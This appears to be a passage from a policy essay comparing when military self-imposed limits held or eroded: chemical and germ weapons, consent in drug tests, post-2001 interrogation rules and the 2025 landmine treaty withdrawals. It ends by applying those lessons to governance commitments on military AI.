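| Limit | Who could undo it | Public | Independent review | Precise | Wanted | Retaliation | Complaint | Outcome |
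|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgewood, 1953–75 | Inside | No? | No | No | Yes | – | No | Eroded |
| Gulf War consent, 1990–91 | Outside | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Waived |
| Air Force stimulants, 1991–96 | Inside | ? | No | Yes? | Yes | – | No? | Reversed |
| German gas, 1915 | Inside | Yes | No | No | Split | Yes | No | Broken |
| Tear gas in Vietnam | Inside? | Yes? | No | No | Yes | No? | No | Eroded |
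| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Outside | Yes | No | Yes | No? | Yes | No | Held |
| Submarines, 1939–41 | Inside? | Yes | No | Yes | Split | Yes? | No | Broken |
| Germ weapons, from 1969 | Outside | Yes | No? | Yes? | No | Yes | No | Held |
| Autonomous weapons | Inside | Yes | No | No | Yes? | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Pentagon AI policy | Inside | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No? | Undecided |

A question mark means that a careful reader could score the entry differently. For example, Hitler told his submarine captains to obey the treaty, so he formally controlled the limit, but by October 1939 they were largely ignoring it. Washington controlled tear gas in Vietnam until it gave the commander there general permission. The Army's consent rule was secret at first, but from 1962 an ordinary regulation repeated most of it. It is unclear whether outsiders could read the Air Force's 1991 order against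 stimulants.

Insiders could undo five of the settled limits, and all five gave way. Three others could be undone only with an outsider's agreement, and two of those held. The third, on giving soldiers unapproved drugs without consent, gave way only through a written waiver that expired after a year. The services also had little use for what they were giving up under the two limits that held.

Publicity did not reliably preserve limits. The rules on gas in 1915 and on submarines in 1939 were public, and both failed. The ability to retaliate also doesn't distinguish well between limits that held and limits that failed, since Britain and Germany could retaliate in kind against both submarine and gas attacks. Independent review and a right to complain were missing from the limits that held and from most of those that failed. No case fully had either feature, so the comparison can't show whether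 they help.

Precise wording seems to have affected how limits eroded more than whether they did. The three vague limits with known outcomes, at Edgewood, at Ypres and in Vietnam, all eroded at least partly through exemptions, because officials could decide that a test was an exercise or that a gas cylinder was not a projectile. When the wording was clear, someone usually had to take responsibility for setting the limit aside. The Pentagon had to ask the FDA for a waiver, and Admiral Stark had to sign an order for unrestricted submarine warfare. The German submariners were the exception, because they simply broke a clear rule.

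### Pairs of cases

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described a stricter way to compare cases, the method of difference. An investigator looks for one case in which an effect occurs and another in which it doesn't, with only one other difference between them. That difference is then the cause, or a necessary part of it.

The limits on submarine warfare and gas in the Second World War make the closest comparison. The same governments had publicly and clearly accepted both limits, and faced the same enemies in the same years. Neither limit had independent reviewers, and both sides could retaliate. The limits differed in who could undo them and whether a service wanted to use the forbidden method. The first difference is doubtful because Hitler had formal authority over both. The remaining explanation, which Legro supports, is that the German navy wanted to attack trade, but the American submarine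 order doesn't fit it.

Comparing Germany's decisions about gas in 1915 and after 1939 is less helpful. By 1939 the treaty covered every method of delivering gas, Hitler made the decision instead of a general, and the army no longer expected gas to help it win. German officers also remembered the earlier gas war. Any of these changes could explain the different result.

A third comparison comes from a single announcement in November 1969, when President Nixon gave up germ weapons and the first use of lethal gas but kept tear gas and herbicides. Usefulness may explain the difference, since American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and had no plans that depended on germ weapons. The risk of retaliation may also explain it, because the Soviet Union could respond to a germ attack with its own, while the enemy in Vietnam had little to retaliate with.

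Edgewood and Operation Whitecoat offer another comparison within the Army. One difference is that a church supported Whitecoat's volunteers, but these men had already refused to carry weapons and may have been readier than most to refuse an experiment.

### Did it matter whether the accusation was true?

In cases where later evidence settles whether the enemy had broken a limit, there is little sign that true accusations led militaries to relax their own limits more often than false ones did. This is evidence against the view that real enemy violations caused the relaxation.

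| What officials believed about the enemy | Limit gave way | Limit held |
|---|---|---|
| True | British gas after Ypres; Gulf War consent | American gas against Japan; American germ weapons after Soviet cheating came to light |
| False | German gas, 1915; Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | German nerve agents, 1943, if Otto Ambros's account is accurate |

In 1915 the German and British armies each used gas after accusing the enemy of using it, though only Britain's accusation was true. The Air Force's return to amphetamines and the American use of tear gas in Vietnam had practical reasons that did not depend on an enemy's breach.

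One explanation is that officials could rarely check an accusation in time. They acted on what they believed, and a false belief that an enemy is cheating feels the same as a true one. The truth of the accusation still matters a great deal to whether relaxing a limit was justified. For example, Iraq's record made the Gulf War waiver much easier to defend than the Soviet germ programme.

### How small departures become normal

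The erosion at Edgewood took years, and it is hard to find a day when anyone decided to abandon consent. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process at NASA. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket had failed. Such seals had been coming back damaged for years. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

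Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes starting from the same assumption and abandoning it in the thirteenth month of research, after finding that three of the most controversial supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. When engineers found damage after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard and became a precedent after the next safe flight. Engineers and managers accepted more and more damage over time, and they usually agreed with each other. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

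In 1985, NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight up to *Challenger*. A NASA waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review, though members of the commission that investigated the accident thought he was ignoring the rule. In any institution, counting waivers does no good if everyone has come to regard them as routine.

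The Army's approvals at Edgewood and the use of tear gas in Vietnam expanded in a similar way. Each step went only a little further than the one before, and an officer who approved the last step could cite the earlier ones as precedents.

The comparison with NASA has limits. NASA's engineers mostly believed that the shuttle was safe, while Edgewood's planners knew they were hiding LSD from the people who would drink it. Vaughan's theory also doesn't explain a sudden, deliberate decision such as Stark's order on the day of Pearl Harbor. Some of the people involved object to this kind of explanation, including Roger Boisjoly, who told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Boisjoly was the contractor's engineer who argued hardest against the launch.

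Vaughan answers such complaints partly on practical grounds. If the causes lie in budgets, schedules and routines, dismissing a few managers will not remove them, because their successors will face the same pressures. In a 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on *Challenger*, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. One correct prediction is modest support, since shuttles were dangerous under any theory, but it is a reason to doubt that the Army could have fixed Edgewood by replacing its doctors.

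### What militaries learn from near-accidents

An organisation could stop this drift by noticing its near misses. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives reasons to think militaries do this badly. They seldom review a practice they believe is working, so they tend to learn only after a failure. Senior officers can avoid responsibility by blaming a junior operator, which is also cheaper than changing the system. Operators know this, so they have reason not to report mistakes.

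Sagan's examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana seriously violated safety rules by rigging their nuclear missiles so they could launch them without outside authorisation. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles and then launched a tenth on a scheduled test, apparently without considering how this might look to Moscow. On 28 October, a radar operator loaded a training tape, and the air defence command briefly believed that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The military did not change the procedures involved, and American commands repeated many of the same risky operations in October 1973, during a brief nuclear alert over the Arab-Israeli war.

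Waltz doubts that the danger is so great, because a country with nuclear weapons has every incentive to look after them. Nobody has yet fought an accidental nuclear war, which is some evidence for this view. Sagan doesn't deny this success. In an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety*, he wrote that the military did better than anyone should have expected and that its problems were "not the product of incompetent organizations" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

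When militaries learn, it is often because outsiders or stubborn specialists make them. In the 1950s the Air Force planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise attack could easily destroy. It changed the plan after civilian analysts at RAND bypassed the bomber command and briefed senior Air Force leaders. In 1980 a repairman dropped a socket into a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and the missile later exploded, killing another airman, David Livingston. The Air Force blamed Livingston for switching on a fan. Sagan explains in *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar, that this accident and others like it led to safer weapons. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, designed the safety devices and often had to overcome opposition from senior Air Force officials.

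Secrecy helps to explain why the deaths of Harold Blauer and Ronald Maddison did so little to improve consent in the chemical tests, because it kept the facts from outsiders who might have insisted on a change. The errors of the Gulf War led to new law because sick veterans made them public and Congress could act.

### Why a manager may prefer not to know

Secrecy can also weaken supervision by people who are entitled to the secrets. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, model a researcher who wants to try something controversial and a manager who could stop it. If the work causes a scandal, whoever authorised it suffers most of the political damage, and the other suffers only a fraction. The manager can therefore benefit from not checking on the research, even if checking would be effortless and reveal everything.

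An invented example shows why. Suppose a secret drug trial has a 30% chance of producing something worth 25 to the manager. Assume for simplicity that a scandal is certain, and that the manager loses 10 from it after approving the trial but only 2 if they didn't know. Approving is worth 0.3 × 25 − 10 = −2.5, so the manager would refuse if asked. Not knowing is worth 0.3 × 25 − 2 = 5.5. This gives the researcher a reason not to ask and the manager a reason not to check.

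Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to MKULTRA, the CIA's secret drug programme. It also fits the Army's habit of approving types of research without asking which drugs the researchers would use. But Joseph and Poznansky's other main example is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. Such satellites helped to disprove the missile gap, so secrecy also protected one of the best ways to correct false claims about an enemy. Making all military research public would therefore have a drawback. A narrower remedy is to publish the ethical limit and keep the research secret, as the Army could have done with its consent rule in 1953.

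### Review boards and inspectors general

A reviewer needs independence and a source of information that the programme doesn't control. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they visited infrequently and, Vaughan found, heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Doubts also got lost in the agency's own launch reviews. Engineers at the lowest level argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

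The Gulf War review board had a similar problem, because it may not have known that another board had recommended giving the botulinum vaccine only with consent. The FDA was more independent, but it had no way to enforce the Pentagon's promise to inform the troops. The later requirement for three members from outside the government addresses the need for independence. The requirement to record each dose may matter as much, because reviewers can check the records.

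Inspectors general usually get involved later. They audit and investigate an agency from within, but normally can't order it to stop. According to *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, a law review article, they get most of their influence by publishing reports, attracting the attention of Congress and the press, and referring cases to law enforcement. Secrecy makes it much harder to publish reports or attract attention. The CIA's inspector general did get results in private with the 1963 report on MKULTRA, as the National Security Archive notes, but the programme was already ten years old. The Army's inspector general explained what had gone wrong at Edgewood only after Congress and the press had started asking questions.

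In *Protecting Rights from Within?*, Sinnar points out that courts and Congress are often reluctant to restrain the executive on national security. Many scholars have therefore put their hopes in internal watchdogs but paid little attention to what they achieve. In a later article, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), Sinnar gives these watchdogs a "necessary but limited role" and warns that they may drift from protecting rights towards protecting national security, their agency's main job.

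The independence of inspectors general also depends on the president. Public Citizen counts more removals by President Trump than by all other presidents combined. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the view that Trump has brought them under control "largely, but not entirely, correct" and puts much of the responsibility on Congress. An inspector who can be dismissed for an unwelcome report may still find the truth, but has a strong reason to soften the findings.

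### Does military usefulness explain everything?

A simpler explanation is that militaries keep the limits that barely hinder them and escape the rest. Of the features compared, how much a service wants the capability fits the outcomes best. On this view, outside control is a side effect of a service not wanting a weapon and so not trying to take control of it.

The best evidence against this comes from limits that held for a time although a service wanted them gone:

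- In 1950 civilian advisers refused a general's proposal to irradiate healthy volunteers for the nuclear aircraft project.
- In 1975 President Ford's order took away the use of tear gas to drive enemy soldiers from bunkers, which commanders in Vietnam had valued.
- In 2004 a federal judge stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination while the Pentagon was still defending it.

Each time, someone outside the service had the power to refuse. None of these victories was complete, and the last was temporary. Someone who thinks military usefulness explains which limits survive can say that the services would have fought harder if they had needed these things. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any limit that survives can be called unimportant afterwards. A fair test has to establish what a service wanted before anyone knows the result.

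Usefulness also can't explain how limits gave way. The Pentagon wanted its way in 1990 as much as the Army did in 1959, but soldiers in the Gulf had a published rule, an expiry date and a court that would hear them. A failure as long as Edgewood's probably required both a service that wanted something and a rule it could reinterpret alone.

### How much ten cases can show

Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, shows that Mill explicitly rejected this use of his method to study society. Mill meant it for subjects like chemistry, where an experimenter can add one ingredient and leave the rest alone. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, notes that scholars who compare historical cases this way are usually using a weaker version, since they can't remove the suspected cause and put it back.

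Both versions also require strong assumptions. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four: the cause always produces the effect, there are no measurement errors, there is only one cause, and causes don't interact. All four are doubtful here. The table entries with question marks could easily be wrong, and a service's wishes very likely interact with its control over the rule.

Sekhon's remedy is to compare probabilities. Among the eight settled cases, the limit gave way in all five where insiders could undo it and in one of the three where they couldn't. If the two limits that held were distributed at random among the eight cases, both would be among the three that insiders couldn't undo 3 times in 28, or about 11% of the time. That is suggestive for a single feature chosen in advance. But with seven independent features, each with the same 11% chance, at least one would match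 the outcomes this well by chance about 55% of the time.

The cases aren't independent. Governments wrote the Geneva Protocol because of the gas war that began in 1915, and senators pressured Ford into issuing his order because of Vietnam. The features tend to occur together. A service that badly wants something tends to get control of it, write the rules loosely and keep outsiders away, so the table can't show which of these eroded the limits.

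Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, defines causation by what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. By that standard, some of the best evidence comes from following a single programme over time. Army researchers still wanted data from soldiers in 1984, but Congress had by then made their funding conditional on consent, and the paperwork that GAO checked was far better than Edgewood's had been. Attitudes to medical research had also changed everywhere, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the law.

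Even a weak comparison can suggest what to look for, a defence of small studies given in teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. The most informative cases would be those in which a military service, on its own authority, kept a limit on something it badly wanted. If there are many such cases, outside control matters less than it seems to here. The evidence would mostly be refused requests and proposals that nobody sent, and historians are least likely to find records of these.

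## Two further tests: interrogation after 2001 and landmine bans after 2022

Two cases not used in the comparison can test it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States loosened its rules on interrogating prisoners. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five European countries left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and the Trump administration dropped most American limits on these mines. Applying the scoring rules before looking at events guards only slightly against hindsight, because both outcomes were already well known.

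### What the scores suggest about interrogation

Before 2001, American military interrogators worked from a public Army field manual, last revised in 1992. It listed 17 permitted approaches, such as flattering prisoners or playing on their fears. It classed beatings, prolonged standing in abnormal positions and abnormal sleep deprivation as torture, and warned that force produces unreliable answers. Interrogators who doubted whether a technique was legal had to ask whether it would break the law if an enemy used it on an American prisoner.

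The Geneva Conventions and a criminal statute against torture also applied, and neither the Army nor the president could change them alone. But the Pentagon's leaders could set the manual aside, and the executive's lawyers could decide which prisoners the treaties covered. Control therefore scores as "inside", with a question mark. Nobody independent reviewed particular methods, and no court would hear the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay until 2004. Fear of retaliation was a weak restraint in the fight against al-Qaeda, and commanders badly wanted information.

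These scores suggest that the limit would be relaxed and that, because the manual named specific forbidden acts, someone would have to sign an authorization.

### From resistance training to Guantánamo

In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda, which was not a party to them. He wrote that a situation "ushered in not by us, but by terrorists" required new legal thinking. He told the armed forces to treat detainees humanely, but to follow Geneva principles only as far as military necessity allowed. His counsel, Alberto Gonzales, was still making the argument two years later, when he opened a White House (2004) briefing on interrogation by reminding reporters who the country was fighting.

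The new methods came largely from a training programme called SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), which prepares American troops for captors who ignore the Geneva Conventions. Instructors hood students and put them in stress positions to teach them to resist. Senator Carl Levin, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), said officials turned these techniques "on their head" and used them on prisoners.

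The training drew on methods that Chinese interrogators had used on captured airmen during the Korean War. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the Air Force and later an editor of *The Manipulation of Human Behavior*, published a chart of those methods in 1957, and SERE instructors taught from it at Guantánamo in December 2002. Unlike the enemy drug technique the CIA had tried to match in the 1950s, these methods were real, but the Chinese had used them to get propaganda, not the truth. Human Rights First (2008) points out that the training simulated tactics meant to produce false confessions.

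### The lawyers' objections

On 11 October 2002 the general in charge of interrogation at Guantánamo asked to use techniques beyond those in the manual. When the Joint Staff consulted the services in early November, all of them raised legal objections. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) quotes the Air Force's "serious concerns regarding the legality of many of the proposed techniques". Captain Jane Dalton, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began the fuller review the services wanted. By her account, the chairman told her to stop because William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, wanted it stopped.

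Haynes then sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page recommendation that did not mention the services' objections. The only legal analysis attached to it came from a lieutenant colonel at Guantánamo. Rumsfeld signed on 2 December, 52 days after the request. He approved hooding, stress positions, isolation, removal of clothing, 20-hour interrogations and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners. He added in a handwritten note that he stood for eight to ten hours a day, and asked why prisoners' standing was limited to four hours.

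Two weeks later, naval criminal investigators told Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, about the interrogations. In *Statement for the Record*, Mora (2004) describes repeatedly warning Haynes that the methods were unlawful. On 15 January 2003 he sent Haynes a draft memo of his objections and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the Pentagon suspended the techniques. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day, 44 days after approving them.

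The comparison did not predict this. It has no feature for an insider willing to object in writing, and its scores implied that only Congress or a court could stop the practice.

Mora's success did not last. Rumsfeld appointed a working group that included Mora and service lawyers, but in effect told it to follow a new Justice Department opinion, which held that the president's wartime powers could override the laws against torture. Senior uniformed lawyers from all four services objected in writing. The Pentagon completed the group's report without showing Mora the final version, and in April Rumsfeld approved 24 techniques for Guantánamo, some of them outside the manual. The Torture Database's *Navy Memo* summarises senior officials' efforts to overrule Mora. Hegseth dismissed lawyers in 2025, but these officials didn't need to, because the lawyers could only advise and officials could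 take another lawyer's advice instead.

The December memo continued to have effects after Rumsfeld withdrew it. Troops in Afghanistan had obtained the list of techniques by January 2003, and the Senate Armed Services Committee traced the spread of similar methods to Iraq, where soldiers photographed themselves abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Mora had feared something like this, and his memo describes "force drift", in which interrogators who find some force useful come to believe that more must be better. This resembles the process Vaughan found at NASA, but it took months rather than years. When the committee's report came out, Levin (2009), in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame to low-ranking soldiers.

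### Congress restores the limit

The Abu Ghraib photographs became public in April 2004. In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, whose main provisions the Senate had approved 90 to 9. The act banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody and limited military interrogators to the techniques in the Army's manual. It did not apply the manual to the CIA, and it let the Army continue to rewrite the manual on its own.

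The Army tightened its interrogation rules in 2006, even though the comparison suggests that a service will loosen a limit it can rewrite alone. The new edition of its manual banned waterboarding, hooding, dogs and forced nudity by name, although an appendix let interrogators separate some prisoners from others and guaranteed those prisoners only four hours' sleep a day. The change is evidence against the importance of outside control, but it is weaker evidence because Congress was watching closely and many commanders no longer wanted the harsher methods. In a 2007 letter, General David Petraeus told his troops that what set them apart from their enemies "is how we behave". The Senate Armed Services Committee put the letter at the start of its summary, which is reprinted in Truthdig's *Senate Panel's Report on U.S. Torture Abuse*.

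President Obama extended the manual to the CIA by executive order in 2009. Congress turned his order into a statute in 2015, after a Senate vote of 78 to 21, and required the Pentagon to publish any change to the manual 30 days before it takes effect. In January 2017 President Trump said he thought torture worked but that he would defer to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. Because of the statute, revoking Obama's order would no longer have freed the CIA from the manual.

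### Whether the methods produced intelligence

The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that the Pentagon's policies had "damaged our ability to collect accurate intelligence that could save lives". The committee was judging the policy as a whole and could not compare similar prisoners questioned in different ways. Its record of hearings, *The Origins of Aggressive Interrogation Techniques* (2008), includes testimony from Colonel Steven Kleinman, an experienced interrogator who had worked for the agency that oversees SERE training and had objected to the use of SERE methods in Iraq.

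Two psychologists from the SERE programme had designed the CIA's interrogation programme. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its study of the CIA programme. The study examined the 20 successes the CIA had cited most often and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. Seven of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the harshest methods had produced no intelligence in CIA custody. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but maintained that its prisoners had supplied valuable information, and its director said nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. Republican members objected that the committee's staff had interviewed none of the officers involved.

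The CIA's reply has some merit, since it is uncertain whether a prisoner who talked after mistreatment would have talked without it. But the agency had justified the methods by claiming that they got information nothing else could, so the uncertainty weakens its case. Harsh interrogation also produced unreliable information. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA had handed over to Egypt, said under such interrogation there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim to argue for war in February 2003, and al-Libi withdrew it a year later.

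Al-Qaeda plainly ignored the law of war, so the first premise of the adversary-advantage claim was true. But al-Qaeda's brutality towards prisoners was not what made it dangerous, and officials never showed that imitating this brutality would help defeat it.

### What the scores suggest about the mine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, and members can't attach reservations. They can leave on six months' notice if they explain their reasons in full, but a country at war when the notice expires stays bound until the war ends. A separate treaty of 2008 bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, and has similar exit rules.

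Both treaties were public and precise, and governments needed their parliaments' approval to leave. The armed forces were divided over whether they wanted the weapons back. On these measures the bans resemble the limits that held more than those that failed, so they should have survived. They did not survive in Russia's neighbours, which is the clearest failure of the comparison.

### Six withdrawals

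Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament approved the exit by 103 votes to one in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. Amnesty International (2025) called the two steps part of a "disturbing trend". The first exit may have made the second easier, but fear of Russia could explain both.

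| Country | Parliamentary vote, 2025 | Notice to the UN | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April, 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May, 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June, approved | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June, 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | June, 413 to 15 in the lower house | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

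No country had left the mine ban before, according to *Statement by the 22MSP President* (Ichikawa, 2025). The votes to leave passed by wide margins, even where the threshold was high. Lithuania's government needed at least 85 votes and won 107 (Kyiv Independent, *Lithuanian parliament backs denunciation of anti-personnel mine ban convention*). In Latvia, all 14 votes against leaving came from two parties (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

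All five governments cited Russia's war. Their accusation was accurate, since Russia never joined the treaty and its forces have mined Ukraine on a vast scale. It applies less well to Belarus. In *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, a comment from a Belarusian think tank, Ivanova (2026) points out that Belarus remains in the treaty and finished destroying 3.4 million mines in 2017. That may not reassure Poland or Lithuania, because Russian troops invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory in 2022.

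The third premise, that the ban prevented an adequate defence, was much more doubtful. In 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving the treaty. Their commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines", and that watching minefields would tie up soldiers in peacetime. Estonian commanders also thought they could defend their country without leaving the treaty.

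Supporters of leaving the treaty could point to 2023, when dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. Delval and Rogers (2026), writing for an Estonian defence institute, explain how mines slow an attacker and push troops into areas where artillery and drones can hit them. But their military argument is about mines in general, and the treaty already permitted anti-vehicle mines. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, gave a more specific reason, quoted in South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*. He said that Russia attacks with masses of infantry, which anti-vehicle mines do little to stop.

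In Latvia and Estonia, politicians were keener than generals to drop the landmine ban. This contradicts the assumption behind the comparison, that a military service would want to drop a limit and outsiders might refuse. Requiring a parliament's consent protects a limit only if the parliament is more reluctant to drop it than the people seeking that consent.

As for the fourth premise, leaving the ban was unlikely to provoke Russia into laying more mines. The heaviest risk falls on the withdrawing countries' own civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts the civilian share at 84% or more. None of those casualties came from the withdrawals, and the Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts. If they do lay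 them, the mines could endanger farmers and returning refugees for decades.

### Ukraine and the wartime clause

Ukraine joined the mine ban in 2005 and could not lawfully leave once it was at war. But it has used anti-personnel mines since 2022, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, because the treaty's purpose is to restrain armies in war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected the suspension that December.

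Ukraine's predicament gave its neighbours a reason to leave the treaty quickly. The drafters had barred withdrawal during a war so that the ban would hold when armies most wanted to break it. But a country that expects to be attacked, and thinks it may then want mines, has to withdraw while it is still at peace, so the clause probably encouraged these five to leave.

### Five American decisions in eleven years

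The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, so its limits on them were policies that a president could change alone. Judging by the scores, such a limit should end as soon as the president and the Pentagon both want to remove it.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama stops production and bans use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020 | Trump permits self-destructing mines anywhere |
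| June 2022 | Biden restores the ban outside Korea |
| November 2024 | Biden makes an exception to send mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump cancels Biden's policy, and Hegseth again permits self-destructing mines anywhere |

That prediction was right in 2020 and again in 2025. It does not explain why Biden restored the limit in between, and the comparison gives no basis for predicting a restoration that requires only a change of president.

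In 2020 the White House said that Obama's restrictions on landmines could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage during a conflict against our adversaries". The Department of Defense based its new policy partly on an internal study completed in 2018. The policy allowed commanders to use mines in "exceptional circumstances". When reporters asked for an example, an official answered that "war is exceptional", which would make any war qualify.

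Biden's 2024 decision was a waiver, since his general policy stayed in place. As Mutalov (2024) reports in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said the Ukrainians needed ways to slow the Russian advance, which was a concrete need in a war already under way. In his memo (Department of War, 2025), Hegseth argues more broadly that mines are a "force multiplier" against enemies who may have larger forces. He does not claim that any enemy has gained an advantage by using mines, or that a particular American defence would fail without them.

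The memo still bars American forces from using persistent mines and requires every mine to be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. It also recognises a weaker treaty that the United States has joined, the Amended Mines Protocol. For every 10,000 mines scattered from the air or by artillery, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120 days.

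Regional commanders decide when to use landmines and need only tell the secretary afterwards. Hegseth wanted a permanent policy within 90 days, but as of early December 2026 the interim policy was still the latest known to have been published.

American use of landmines has changed less than the rules governing it. Abramson reports only one isolated use of anti-personnel mines since the 1990s treaty campaign, in Afghanistan in 2002. Presidents twice removed the written limit, but there is no public sign that commanders used the freedom they gained. This differs from Edgewood, where the written rule remained in place but practice gradually departed from it.

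### Speed, openness and scope

Insiders could undo seven of the settled limits on their own, and all seven gave way. These now include the interrogation manual in 2002 and American mine policy. Undoing six others required an outsider's agreement, counting the two weapons treaties and the interrogation statutes separately, and three of those held. Limits that insiders control still seem likely to give way, but requiring an outsider's agreement looks like a much less reliable protection than it did before these cases.

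The treaty slowed the governments down. The Baltic states were no longer bound by the mine ban 284 days after their ministers jointly recommended withdrawing, and Poland after 339 days, whereas Hegseth's interim policy took effect the day he signed it. But Latvia's parliament passed its law "as a matter of urgency", according to the Saeima's *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2025), and Human Rights Watch called the approval process in all five countries formal but rushed.

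The difference in openness was greater. Each European government had to give its reasons to every other member, and opponents had months to respond, though the 101 Nobel laureates and the group of African governments among them persuaded no government to stay. Hegseth did not announce his memo. The public learned of it 17 days later, when *The Washington Post* obtained it and published a story that the Daily Herald reprinted as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

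The treaty allows no reservations, so a government that wanted only self-destructing mines for wartime use had to give up the whole ban, including the parts on production and transfer. In this respect the treaty made the relaxation broader, whereas Hegseth could keep the American ban on persistent mines while dropping the rest.

But the treaty had also required its members to destroy their mines, and voting to leave did not restore them. Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015, and *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises its plan to buy another million. Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016 and has discussed making up to a million new ones. The United States had kept a stockpile through every change of policy, and Hegseth ordered the services to destroy only mines that were unsafe or no longer worked.

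## What the record predicts for military AI commitments

Countries that joined the mine ban treaty had to destroy their mines, so leaving it did not give them a weapon to use. A limit on military AI usually leaves the software in place, so a government that drops the limit can use the software immediately. A government can also drop almost any current limit on its own. In the earlier cases, all seven limits that insiders could undo gave way, while three of the six that required an outsider's agreement to undo held.

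Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short run of results by adding one imaginary case of each outcome. It gives an 8 in 9 chance (89%) that the next limit under insiders' control fails, and a 4 in 8 chance (50%) for the next limit that needs outside agreement. These are rough starting points, because the cases were not a random sample and some limits took years to fail, such as the Hague promise on gas projectiles, which lasted from 1899 to 1915.

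### Supplier terms and the autonomy directive

Suppliers' usage terms are the limits most likely to disappear openly. In a January memorandum, Hegseth ordered any-lawful-use clauses into every AI contract, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic when the company refused. In June the president extended the policy from contracts to the software itself. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders need that assurance in battle, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

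Hegseth has less reason to cancel Directive 3000.09, because its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" sounds reassuring but forbids very little, and officials can avoid the senior reviews through exemptions, definitions and waivers. The Army treated its consent rule much the same way at Edgewood. The Senate's draft would make the directive more likely to survive by putting the reviews into statute.

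### A declaration and three summits

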